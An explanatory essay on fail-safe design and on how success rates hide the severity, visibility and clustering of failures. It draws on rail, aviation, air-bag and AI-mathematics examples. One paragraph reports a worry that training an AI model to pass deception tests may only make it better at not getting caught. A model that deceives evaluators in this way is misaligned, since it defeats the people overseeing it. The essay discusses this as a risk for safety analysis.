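# Fail-safe design for techniques that usually work: how to weigh the failures that remain

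## Failures, harm and what a success rate leaves out

In fail-safe design, engineers assume that some failures will happen and design the system so that those failures do little damage. A lift that loses power stops between floors instead of dropping. A gas boiler cuts off its fuel when the flame goes out. Railways have long used the idea, and it has since spread to chemical plants, aircraft, computing and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

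Fail-safe design matters most for techniques that usually work. A technique's success rate is the share of uses, over a stated set of cases, in which it does its job. Many useful techniques have a high success rate but still fail sometimes. A fraud filter, or a method for training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, may work 95 or 99 times out of 100. People deciding whether to use such a technique will usually see its success rate first, and sometimes nothing else. But the rate counts failures without measuring how much harm each one does. A technique with a higher success rate than its rival can still do ten times as much damage. Simple arithmetic and a few terms from safety engineering are enough to show this.

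### From fault to harm

Engineers distinguish what is wrong inside a system from what the system does as a result. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, provides a widely used vocabulary for this in computing, which describes a chain from fault to error to failure. A fault is the underlying cause, such as a perished rubber seal or a wrong line of code. When the fault becomes active, it produces an error, which is an incorrect state inside the system. A failure occurs when the error causes the system to deliver incorrect service to the people or machines that rely on it. The chain often stops before that point, because a fault can stay inactive for years and many errors never affect the service.

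Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, uses the opposite order, in which a failure results in a fault. Its entry *failure* (2015) defines a failure as a loss of the ability to perform as required, and its entry *fault* (2015) treats a fault as the inability that remains afterwards. The two usages conflict less than they seem to, because one part's failure is a fault in the larger system. When a hose on a train bursts, the hose has failed, and the burst hose is now a fault in the train.

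A failure mode is a particular way something can fail. Electropedia's examples are a valve that does not open and an engine that does not start. The mode matters because a valve can also fail to close, and which failure does damage depends on what is in the pipe. Harm is the damage, primarily injury to people, though *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) also counts lost equipment, missions, money and information. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a loaded train standing unsecured on a slope.

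The railway air brake shows how much designers can improve safety by choosing how a system fails. In the simplest design, which railway engineers call straight air, the driver sends compressed air down a pipe to push the brake shoes against the wheels. If a hose bursts, the pressure is lost and the brakes stop working. George Westinghouse reversed this in the nineteenth century. In his system, each car carries its own tank of compressed air, and the brakes stay off while a pipe running the length of the train is at full pressure. When that pressure drops, a valve on each car lets air from the tank into the brake cylinder, which applies the brakes. The driver brakes by lowering the pressure in the pipe, and a burst hose stops the train because it lowers the pressure too.

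A safe state is a condition that a system can enter after a failure and in which it causes little or no harm. A train at a standstill is in a safe state because it seldom hurts anyone. A fail-safe system is designed so that specified failures lead to a safe state. The US Department of Energy's definition, *Fail-Safe*, adds that the system must both become and stay safe, even when it loses the energy that drives it. What counts as safe varies by use, so a note in Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015) leaves each application to define its safe conditions. Leveson points out that train doors, for example, must stay shut unless the train is standing at a platform, but must also open anywhere in an emergency.

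Some systems have no safe state within reach. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, contrasts a nuclear power plant, which operators can shut down as a first line of defence, with an aircraft in flight, whose crew often cannot shut systems down. Equipment that would be dangerous to stop has to be fail-operational, meaning that it must keep working after specified failures. Graceful degradation is a middle course in which a system loses some of its functions and keeps the rest. Avižienis and colleagues call this a partial failure and say it can take the form of slow, limited or emergency service.

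All of these definitions cover only *specified* failures, and a runaway train in Quebec shows why that limit matters. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope about seven miles from the town of Lac-Mégantic. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, the engineer set seven hand brakes. The company's rules required at least nine, and holding the train with hand brakes alone would have taken at least 17 and perhaps 26. The engineer tested the hand brakes with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the train stayed put and the test gave a false result.

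Later that night a locomotive caught fire. Firefighters put the fire out and switched the engine off, as railway instructions required, which stopped the air compressor. Pressure then began to leak from the locomotives' independent brake, a separate brake that works by straight air. The Westinghouse-type brakes on the cars should have come on as their pipe lost pressure, but the leak was only about one pound per square inch per minute, too slow and steady to trigger the valves. Just before one in the morning the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles an hour and derailed near the town centre, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. The car brakes were fail-safe if a hose burst, but not if the air leaked slowly. The independent brake was never fail-safe in the Department of Energy's sense, because it releases when its energy supply stops.

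### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its specified function under stated conditions for a stated time. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, whether or not the system performs its function. Leveson, an engineer who has worked on the safety of software and complex systems since the 1980s, writes, "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." Leveson thinks one of the most widespread mistakes in engineering is to treat the two as nearly the same, on the reasoning that nothing can go wrong if nothing fails.

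Her example of an accident without a failed part is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced spurious electrical signals, as expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so they wrote a program that shut down the descent engines on receiving them. The program did this while the spacecraft was still above the ground, and the spacecraft crashed. Both the legs and the software met their specifications. Making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash, because nobody had worked out how the two would interact.

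Reliability and safety can differ even for a whole system. The lander doesn't settle this, because one could argue that it was unreliable as a whole, since it did not land. Leveson gives the clearer example of a chemical plant, which can reliably make its product for years while releasing toxic material over the neighbourhood. The plant's function is to make chemicals, and not poisoning the neighbours is a constraint on how it does so, which the reliability figure doesn't measure.

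A system can also be safe without being reliable. A train whose brake hoses keep bursting will often be late, but it will not run away as long as the brakes come on each time. Leveson notes that human operators have often prevented accidents by ignoring the written procedure, which is unreliable behavior by definition, whereas the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant happened because operators followed the instructions from their training.

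Making a system more reliable sometimes makes it less safe, and vice versa. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure inside is higher and the damage is greater. The conflict is starkest in nuclear weapons, where the best protections against accidental detonation also make the weapon less likely to detonate when its owners want it to.

People who run refineries and chemical plants have reason to find all this a little overstated. Much of their safety comes from equipment whose only job is protection, such as a relief valve or an automatic shutdown system. If that equipment fails to act when the pressure rises, the same event is both a reliability failure and a safety failure. Mostia's *Process Automation Reliability vs. Safety* discusses Leveson's slogan from this perspective and explains that, for process safety specialists, reliability is largely about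 making sure that protective systems are as reliable as required. The usual measure is unavailability, the probability that a protective system will not work when needed.

The two positions are compatible, because which one applies depends on what the system is for. Leveson accepts that in air traffic control or health care safety is part of the mission. Where the specified function is to prevent harm, a failure to perform on demand is a loss of safety, so a success rate comes close to measuring safety. The two can still differ. A shutdown system that halts the plant when there was no danger, which engineers call a spurious trip, lowers reliability but usually hurts no one. Protective equipment can also work perfectly to a specification that overlooks the real hazard, as happened with the Mars Polar Lander. Mostia is himself uneasy about companies that meet the minimum reliability target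 and declare the plant safe, since that presumes perfect knowledge of the risks. Leveson observes that chemical companies often analyse hazards late in the design, or on plants that already exist, when adding a protective device is the only cheap remedy left. Reliability and safety coincide in those plants partly because the designers left so much of the safety to the protective devices.

### Two techniques compared

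Suppose a pharmacy chain is choosing between two software techniques for translating the instructions on medicine labels. Technique A gets 99% of labels right. Its mistakes read like good instructions, so nobody notices them, and each one causes 1,000 units of loss. Technique B gets 90% right. Its mistakes are gibberish, so the pharmacist sees them at once and writes the label by hand, and each one causes 10 units of loss.

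| | Technique A | Technique B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 99% | 90% |
| Failures in 1,000 uses | 10 | 100 |
| How a failure appears | Silent | Noticed |
| Cost of one failure | 1,000 | 10 |
| Loss over 1,000 uses | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The last row is the expected loss, which is the average loss over many repetitions. If *p* is the probability of failure in one use, *c* the loss from one failure and *n* the number of uses, the expected loss is *n* × *p* × *c*. Technique B fails ten times as often as A, but its expected loss is a tenth of A's. To match B, A would have to fail once in 1,000 uses instead of once in 100, raising its success rate from 99% to 99.9%.

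Combining frequency with severity in this way is common practice. Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable, so a system can fall short on either count. The comparison leaves out the value of the successes. A produces 90 more correct labels than B in every 1,000. If each correct label is worth more than 100 units, the additional labels outweigh the extra 9,000 units of loss, and A is the better choice.

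The result also depends heavily on people noticing B's failures. Suppose a failure of B does 10 units of harm if the pharmacist catches it, and 1,000 units, like a failure of A, if the label goes out uncaught. If the pharmacist catches 90% of B's 100 failures in 1,000 uses, 90 do 10 units of harm each and 10 do 1,000 each. The total is 10,900 units, which makes B slightly worse than A. The break-even catch rate is about 91%, so anyone who prefers B because its failures are visible should want good evidence of how often they are caught.

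### Severity, visibility and the people who pay

In the example, every failure of A does the same harm, but real failures of a single mode can differ enormously. In June 1972 the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the passenger floor collapsed, taking with it the control cables that ran through it. Everyone survived, because the aircraft was lightly loaded and its captain had trained himself to steer with the engines alone. In March 1974 the same thing happened to a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died. According to Leveson, the manufacturer had blamed the Windsor incident on the baggage handler who closed the door, and had looked for a way to stop handlers forcing it. A tally of door failures would count two events of the same kind, but the harm depended on the load, the captain and a good deal of luck. The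 first event, in which nobody died, was therefore a poor guide to how much harm the next would do.

A handler could also close the door wrongly and the outside handle would still look right. Reliability engineers distinguish an evident failure, which shows itself in normal use, from a hidden failure, which stays unnoticed until someone needs the lost function. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former reliability engineer at the oil company ExxonMobil, illustrates the difference with tyres (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI). A driver soon notices a flat tyre, but a flat spare can sit in the boot for years. The refinery equivalent is a seldom-used valve that has stuck open, which nobody notices until a furnace malfunctions and someone tries to cut off its fuel.

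Hidden failures do more damage partly because they tend to be in emergency equipment, where they turn a manageable problem into a disaster. People also cannot learn from them. After an evident failure, provided that people survive it, operators can find and repair the fault before it causes another. A hidden failure continues, and may even be recorded as a success. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light to show their position. A few years earlier, Leveson notes, a sister ship had crossed from Dover with its bow doors open and arrived without incident, so a simple count of completed voyages would include that crossing as a success.

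A rising success rate is therefore ambiguous when the people measuring it can count only the failures they see. MIRI's engineer worries that if developers test a model for deceptive behaviour and then train it to pass the test, they may get a model that deceives less or one that is better at not getting caught. The score goes up either way. The essay argues this from incentives in training and includes no experiment to show how often the worse outcome occurs.

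Reversibility is distinct from severity, although irreversible losses are often large. A moderate loss that nobody can undo may deserve more caution than a bigger one that time and money will repair. A wrong label is a nuisance if the patient reads it and queries it, but it may cause permanent injury if the patient follows it for a month. Failures can also happen too quickly for an operator to step in, even when they are evident. In Leveson's comparison, a spacecraft can take ten years and up to a billion dollars to build and only a few minutes to lose.

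The table's totals don't show who bears each loss. Suppose A's silent errors harm patients, while the pharmacy bears the cost of rewriting B's gibberish. A pharmacy that counted only its own losses would record none from A and 1,000 units from B, so it would buy A. In the Lac-Mégantic accident, the railway likewise kept the savings from a repair that contributed to deaths in the town. The lead locomotive's engine had failed eight months earlier. Given the time and cost of a standard repair, the railway patched the engine with an epoxy-like material that was not strong enough, which led to the fire. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada lists this repair among 18 causes and contributing factors.

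### Repeated use

A success rate describes a single use. Someone who uses the technique many times faces a different probability, and it grows quickly. If each use fails with probability *p*, then each succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. If the uses are independent of one another, all *n* of them succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

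A technique that fails once in 1,000 uses (*p* = 0.001) has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 100 uses, a 63% chance in 1,000, and a chance above 99% in 5,000. The average number of failures in 1,000 uses is exactly one, but the chance of any failure is below 100% because some runs of 1,000 contain two or three failures and about 37% contain none. To keep the chance of any failure in 1,000 uses down to 1%, *p* would have to be about one in 100,000. A failure rate that sounds excellent for a surgeon who performs an operation 50 times a year can be far too high for software that runs a million times a day.

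Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured a version of this effect in current AI models. For *Humanity's First Exam*, they wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants and gave them to 18 models several times. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try, and all five scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough. When they had to be consistently right across repeated runs and variants, they averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

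Part of that drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, will be right four times in a row only 88.5% of the time. Even so, all three figures (100%, 97% and 86%) fairly describe the same models on the same questions, and which one matters depends on the user. A person who can recognise a correct answer and ask again is near the 100% case, while a company that feeds the answers straight into an automatic process, with nobody checking them, needs the 86% figure. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong at least once in four attempts, so the exam concentrates on known weak spots and none of the three figures estimates how often these models fail in everyday work.

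Their results also bear on how predictable failures are, since visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A user who knows this can keep pictures away from the model, or check its answers about them, and avoid most of the errors. If 73% of Technique A's failures came from one recognisable kind of label, such as those with unusual dosing schedules, the pharmacy could translate those labels by hand and cut its expected loss from 10,000 units to 2,700, not counting the cost of the labour. If the failures were scattered at random over all labels, the pharmacy couldn't do this, even though the success rate would be the same.

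The formula above assumes that failures don't cluster. Suppose instead that A handles labels in batches of ten, and that each batch has a 1% chance of being entirely wrong and is otherwise entirely right. Over 1,000 uses, or 100 batches, the average number of wrong labels is still ten and the expected loss is still 10,000 units. But the chance of getting through all 1,000 uses without an error rises from around 0.004% with independent failures to about 37%, and any errors come ten at a time. A pharmacy that could deal with one poisoned patient a month might be overwhelmed by ten in an afternoon. It might also see no errors for a long time and conclude that the software was better than it is.

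### When one failure ends the enterprise

Expected loss is a good guide when the same party keeps using the technique after each failure, because good and bad results then have time to average out. It is a poor guide when a failure prevents that party from using the technique again.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 identical firms, each firm earns 100 units from every successful use of a technique that fails once in 1,000 uses. A failure closes the firm for good, at an estimated loss of 50,000 units. The average profit per use is 49.9 units, which is a gain of 99.9 less an expected loss of 50. Over 1,000 uses, the technique therefore appears to be worth 49,900 units to each firm. But more than half of the 1,000 firms will have closed by the 693rd use, and about 632 by the 1,000th. The 49,900 figure is too high because it includes profit from uses that would have come after a firm closed.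 A calculation that stops counting when a firm closes gives an average of about 31,600 units. Even that average obscures the difference between the roughly 368 surviving firms, which made 100,000 units each, and the majority, which lost their business.

Whether an owner should accept such a bet depends on what the owner cares about. An investor with a small stake in all 1,000 firms can rely on the average outcome, but the owner and employees of a single firm cannot. Industry seems to make a similar distinction. MIRI's engineer reports that companies often express financial risks as expected losses but do not usually do this for safety risks. They sort safety risks into classes by likelihood and severity, then work to reduce them.

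The same essay retells a story about Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Some of the scientists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth. Before they had done the calculations, Compton decided that he would leave the project if the probability turned out to be higher than three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so that risk amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. The war was killing millions, so if Compton had considered only expected deaths among people then alive, he could have accepted a far larger risk to end the war a little sooner or to keep Germany from getting the bomb first.

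A defender of expected loss can reply that Compton's limit makes sense if we count the loss as large enough, by including all the people who would never be born as well as the people alive in 1942. Likewise, if the firms count a closure as a loss of more than 99,900 units, the technique no longer shows a profit. MIRI's engineer grants that in theory one can assign a value to any consequence. In practice, when the loss is that large, the decision depends on tiny differences in *p*, and nobody can find *p* by counting past cases when the failure can happen only once. Compton's colleagues could calculate *p* without a record of failures because they understood the physics of the reaction well enough.

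## When a technique that often fails is still a major advance

When failures do little harm, a technique can fail most of the time and still be a major advance. In October 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published what an unreleased AI model had produced after attempting about 4,000 open problems in mathematics. The model found nothing worth publishing on more than 90% of them. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) still thought the day of the release was perhaps the biggest in the history of mathematics. A pharmacy could not use label software that failed that often. Mathematicians can tolerate the failures because a failed proof injures nobody, and because they have good ways of telling a proof from a failed attempt.

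### When a success is cheap to check

Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of algorithm that make random choices. A Monte Carlo algorithm finishes on time but is sometimes wrong, while a Las Vegas algorithm is never wrong but is sometimes slow. Some Las Vegas algorithms stop after a while and report that they have found nothing. Suppose half the boxes in a large warehouse contain a coin, and someone needs a box with a coin. Opening boxes at random until a coin turns up is a Las Vegas method. It always finds a coin, after two boxes on average, but it may take twenty. Stopping after ten boxes even if no coin has turned up, and handing over the last box, is a Monte Carlo method. It never takes more than ten boxes, but about once in 1,000 searches it delivers an empty one.

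Anyone who can check answers quickly can turn a Monte Carlo algorithm into a Las Vegas one by rerunning it until an answer passes the check. If each attempt takes time *a*, each check takes time *k*, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p* independently of the others, a correct answer takes (*a* + *k*)/*p* on average. A low success rate makes correct answers slower to get, but the check still rejects every wrong one.

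Mathematical proofs suit this treatment because a computer can check them. Lean is a programming language built for such checking. An author writes the statement of a theorem and its proof as code, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows from the ones before.

OpenAI posted 722 papers on 372 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That is 9.3% of the problems it tried. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, so by its count the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. In one paper, the model proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and nobody had previously excluded them from a whole strip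 of this kind. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that "if a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," one of the highest honours in mathematics.

The failures were cheap. An average result took about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the chatbot, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues put the cost of this very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each of the 372 results cost about $1,100 to $11,000 including the failures. A mathematician's annual salary would pay for several average results. The zeta function paper was an exception, since it did not come from the standard procedure and probably took far more computing.

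The number of problems the model failed to solve matters to someone deciding whether to pay for an attempt on a new one, but not to a mathematician who wants to use a checked proof. OpenAI had published ten results two months earlier and put the cost of each at less than $2,000. In a note on that release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not revealed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

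About 45% of the October papers came with Lean code, which lets a computer check the proof, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the results without code "could have issues". Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the error to an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two had borrowed from it. Another 14 papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at the frontier.

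Three withdrawals among 722 papers is a tiny share, but it reflects only the errors found in the first day or so. For the papers with complete Lean proofs, OpenAI's model worked much like a Las Vegas algorithm, which returns either a correct answer or nothing. For the rest, it was closer to a Monte Carlo algorithm, which can return a wrong answer, so readers had to look for the mistakes themselves.

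Even a Lean proof needs some human attention, because Lean checks the proof against the statement in the code but cannot check whether that statement is the one the paper claims. Xena gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because the theorem concerns positive whole numbers and Lean's natural numbers include zero (0³ + 0³ = 0³). Lean will accept this statement as well-formed, though it would reject any attempt to prove it. A more practical worry is that the code may contain a true statement that is weaker than the one in the paper. Of 290 theorems in the release that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and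 had posted whatever code it had.

The amount of work this takes varies widely. The statement of the zeta function result is nine lines long and uses a definition from Lean's standard mathematics library, which experts have checked. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formalised, the statement alone relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the crucial ones carefully. Running the check can also require a powerful computer. The same author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at home, and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

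These costs belong in *k*. At a success rate of 9.3% and $1,000 an attempt, each correct result costs about $10,900 on average if checking an attempt costs $10. If an expert must instead spend $10,000 worth of time checking every attempt, the average rises to about $118,000. If checking is expensive enough, a technique that produces hundreds of plausible wrong answers for every right one may be worth nothing, even if the right ones are brilliant.

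### When the bad cases are rare in practice

Some techniques have terrible failures that hardly anyone encounters. The best-known example in computing is the simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in the 1940s for linear programming. Linear programming means finding the best value of a total, such as a refinery's profit, subject to limits that can be written as simple sums, such as the amount of crude oil available. The limits define a many-sided shape, and if there is a best solution, it can be found at one of the shape's corners. The simplex method starts at one corner and keeps moving to a better neighbouring corner until there isn't one.

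In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear programs on which the simplex method performs very badly. With *n* variables, the region of allowed solutions has 2^*n* corners, and Dantzig's original rule for choosing the next corner leads the method through every one. At a million corners a second, a problem with 30 variables would take about 18 minutes and one with 50 variables about 36 years. Yet the simplex method routinely solves real problems with millions of variables, as Roughgarden (2019) explains in *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis*.

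Computer scientists usually rank algorithms by their worst performance on any input of a given size. By that standard the later ellipsoid method is better than the simplex method, because its running time grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In practice the ellipsoid method is not competitive, so anyone who chose between them on worst-case performance alone would pick the worse tool.

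Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng later offered an explanation for the gap. They proved that if the numbers in any linear program, even the worst, are changed by small random amounts, a version of the simplex method solves it in polynomial time on average. The bad cases depend on such exact numbers that a little noise removes them, and data from a real refinery contain plenty of noise. This is better evidence than a long run of successes, because it gives a reason to expect the successes to continue. But it assumes that nobody is choosing the inputs to cause trouble.

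A technique's failures also matter less when they occur in cases nobody cares about. Clustering software, which sorts items such as photographs into groups, faces problems that are intractable in the worst case, yet simple methods usually do well. A possible explanation that Roughgarden discusses is that clustering is hard mainly when the items form no natural groups, so users have little reason to want them sorted. By contrast, plenty of safety equipment is needed most in the hard cases. A flood barrier has an easy job on nearly every day of the year, but its hard cases are the storms the city built it to withstand.

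When the simplex method hits a bad case, the user gets tired of waiting and tries something else. The failure is obvious and usually harmless, but a slow answer in a car's braking system could kill someone. Agrawal, Baruah and Burns (2020), in *The Safe and Effective Use of Learning-Enabled Components in Safety-Critical Systems*, therefore propose letting designers optimise speed for typical conditions while requiring safety in every condition.

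Their worked example is a two-stage calculation that is safe only if the stages together score at least 10 points. For the first stage, the designer can choose a slow component that guarantees 6 points in 30 units of time, or a fast one that takes 10 units and usually scores 6 but guarantees only 4. For the second stage, one component guarantees 4 points in 20 units and another guarantees 7 points in 50. A cautious designer would start with the slow component and finish in 50 units. A cleverer one would start with the fast component and check its score. If it scores 6, the 20-unit component completes the calculation in a total of 30 units. If it scores only 4, the system uses the 50-unit component instead and finishes in 60. The total is at least 10 points either way, so a low score from the fast component delays the result without making the calculation unsafe.

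The scheme depends on a guaranteed minimum for every component. Without that guarantee, the fact that failures have been rare so far doesn't ensure that they will stay rare. Agrawal and colleagues admit that establishing such minimums for machine-learning components will take a large effort, but they see no other way to use those components safely.

### When a failure leaves the user no worse off

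Some safety devices can miss many accidents and still be worth having, because a miss leaves people no worse off than they would be without the device. The US Air Force fits many of its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who fainted in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. With less than four seconds left, Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and made it climb.

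The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash looks imminent, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it takes control, rolls the wings level, climbs at 5 G and then returns control to the pilot.

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system can fail by not acting when the aircraft is about to crash, or by acting when there is no danger. A pilot it fails to rescue is no worse off than in an F-16 without it. But an unnecessary climb could make the aircraft hit another jet flying in close formation, or spoil a low-level attack. The designers' first requirement was therefore that the system do no harm, which includes never sending the aircraft out of control or beyond its limits. The second was that it not interfere with the pilot's flying, and the third was that it prevent collisions, even though that is its purpose. Pilots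 can also override the system, according to Defence Blog. In tests that ended in 2010, it performed 1,670 automatic climbs over 103 flights without a failure.

This ordering means accepting some crashes that a more aggressive system might prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that 75% of F-16 fatalities occur when a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these. On those figures, the system would not prevent roughly 26% of the deaths. Most of these have other causes, such as mid-air collisions, for which the Air Force has been developing a separate system.

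The laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. In *Auto GCAS*, Lockheed Martin, the maker of the F-16, reports 13 pilots saved in 12 incidents, the highest published count. Neither count is dated, so the total may have risen since. Both already exceed the ten lives the Air Force once expected the system to save over the rest of the F-16's service. The Air Force was still upgrading the system in 2026 (U.S. Air Force, *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*, 2026).

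The system could have entered service much earlier. It worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of accident data that turned out to prove little. When Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the programme in 2003, he found that the accident study "did not have denominators", meaning that it counted accidents but not flying hours. After adding the hours, Mapes found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots had reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or had been incapacitated, rather than because of combat or mechanical faults.

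A missed rescue leaves pilots no worse off only if people behave as they did before the system was fitted. If pilots began to fly lower because they trusted the system to save them, or the Air Force cut back training in recovering from a dive, a missed rescue could kill someone who would otherwise have survived. An extra layer of protection can gradually become the only one, and its failures then do much more harm.

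### When gains add up across separate cases

Air bags do not meet the standard of leaving everyone no worse off, because they sometimes kill people. The case for them is that they save many more. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that frontal air bags saved 50,457 lives in the United States between 1987 and 2017. Yet the agency also estimates that a frontal bag reduces a driver's risk of dying in a frontal crash by only about 29%. Of every 100 drivers who would have died in such crashes without a bag, about 71 still die with one.

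These numbers make sense as a total because crashes are largely separate events. An air bag that fails to save a driver in Ohio does not undo the rescue of another in Texas, and no single failure ends the use of air bags. AI researchers call this a low-stakes setting, meaning that no small number of decisions matters much to the overall result and average behaviour is what counts, though the stakes can still be high for the people in any one crash.

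An air bag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second, and early ones inflated hard enough to kill a person sitting too close. NHTSA attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to bags that inflated in low-speed crashes. Many of the dead were children, including infants in rear-facing seats that put their heads next to the bag. More than 80% of those killed were unbelted or improperly restrained.

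Air bags inflated so forcefully partly because of the official test. Manufacturers had to show that their bags would protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-an-hour crash into a barrier, which required a powerful bag. In 1997 NHTSA changed the test to allow gentler bags, and most manufacturers installed them in their 1998 models. The agency also began to let some owners fit a switch to turn the bag off. A rule issued in 2000 and phased in from 2003 added tests with dummies the size of small women and children. Many manufacturers met it with sensors that stop the passenger bag from inflating when a child is in the seat.

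Nearly 90% of the 290 deaths were in vehicles built before 1998, partly because those vehicles had been on the road longer. But NHTSA's later evaluation found that the gentler airbags had greatly reduced the danger to children while largely preserving the protection for adults, so much of the difference is also due to the redesign.

Airbag failures in different crashes are not entirely independent, because cars share parts. The Japanese company Takata supplied many manufacturers with airbag inflators whose chemical propellant deteriorated in heat and humidity. Some exploded and sprayed metal fragments at the cars' occupants. They killed more than two dozen people in the United States and led to the recall of about 67 million inflators there. Airbags still saved far more lives than these inflators took, but the failures all came from one decision about a propellant, and a worse defect in the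 same part could have been catastrophic.

### When a net gain in lives is not enough

Comparing 50,000 lives saved with 290 deaths shows that the early air bags were better than no air bags, but not that the deaths were acceptable. Suppose an early design saves 1,000 people a year and kills 50, while a gentler design saves 990 and kills 5. The early design's net gain of 950 lives is excellent, but the gentler design's is 985. Once the gentler design is available, a manufacturer cannot justify continuing to sell the early one by citing its net gain.

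Releasing the early air bag instead of waiting two years for the gentler design would save a net 1,900 lives. The people who would die during the wait did not choose that risk either, but they would be hard to identify, whereas the family of a child killed by an air bag knows exactly what happened. A regulator who worries only about the visible deaths will delay too long. It is usually best to release the early design, warn the people it endangers, and replace it quickly.

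The total also doesn't show who benefits. Elisa Braver and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 1997 that passenger air bags reduced deaths among front-seat passengers overall. But children under ten were about a third more likely to die in a frontal crash in cars with a passenger bag than in cars with only a driver's bag. Adults who bought these cars accepted a small new risk in return for a larger reduction in an existing one, while children in the front seat were put at greater risk without having a say.

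Someone who counts only lives will answer that a death is equally bad whoever suffers it, and that refusing a technique that saves lives overall also leads to the deaths of people who never agreed to the refusal. This is a good reason not to let every possible victim veto a technique, but it is less persuasive when a simple measure would spare the victims and keep most of the gain. Putting children in the back seat took almost no effort and left the adults' protection intact. If a technique lowers the risk for every group of users, those it happens to kill were still treated fairly. If it raises the risk for one group, that group has a legitimate complaint even when the technique saves lives overall, and the designers owe it a remedy or a very good reason why none exists.

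### When a high success rate is no advance

An Auto GCAS that never intervened would be right on almost every flight, because on almost all of them the aircraft is in no danger of hitting the ground. Its success rate would be close to 100%, but it would save nobody. Doing nothing gives a similarly high success rate whenever the event of interest is rare. If one patient in 1,000 has a disease, a test that gives every patient a negative result is right 99.9% of the time.

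A success rate therefore means little until we compare it with what people would get without the technique. The pharmacy's label software, with its 99% success rate, might be a great improvement in a town with no translators. If the pharmacy already employed human translators who got 99.8% of labels right, the software would produce five times as many errors, though it might still be worth buying for its price or speed.

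A high success rate is also less useful when nobody can tell which results are wrong and other people build on them. Suppose an AI model writes proofs that are right 99% of the time, and nobody checks them. If the errors are independent, a theorem that depends on 50 of those proofs has only about a 61% chance that all of them are right. OpenAI's two dependent papers were discredited within a day, along with the paper they relied on, because somebody noticed the sign error. If nobody had noticed, other mathematicians could have gone on citing all three. A model that solved only 9% of its problems but supplied a reliable check with each solution would be more useful to them than one that was right 99% of the time without supplying any checks.

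## Choosing which way a system fails

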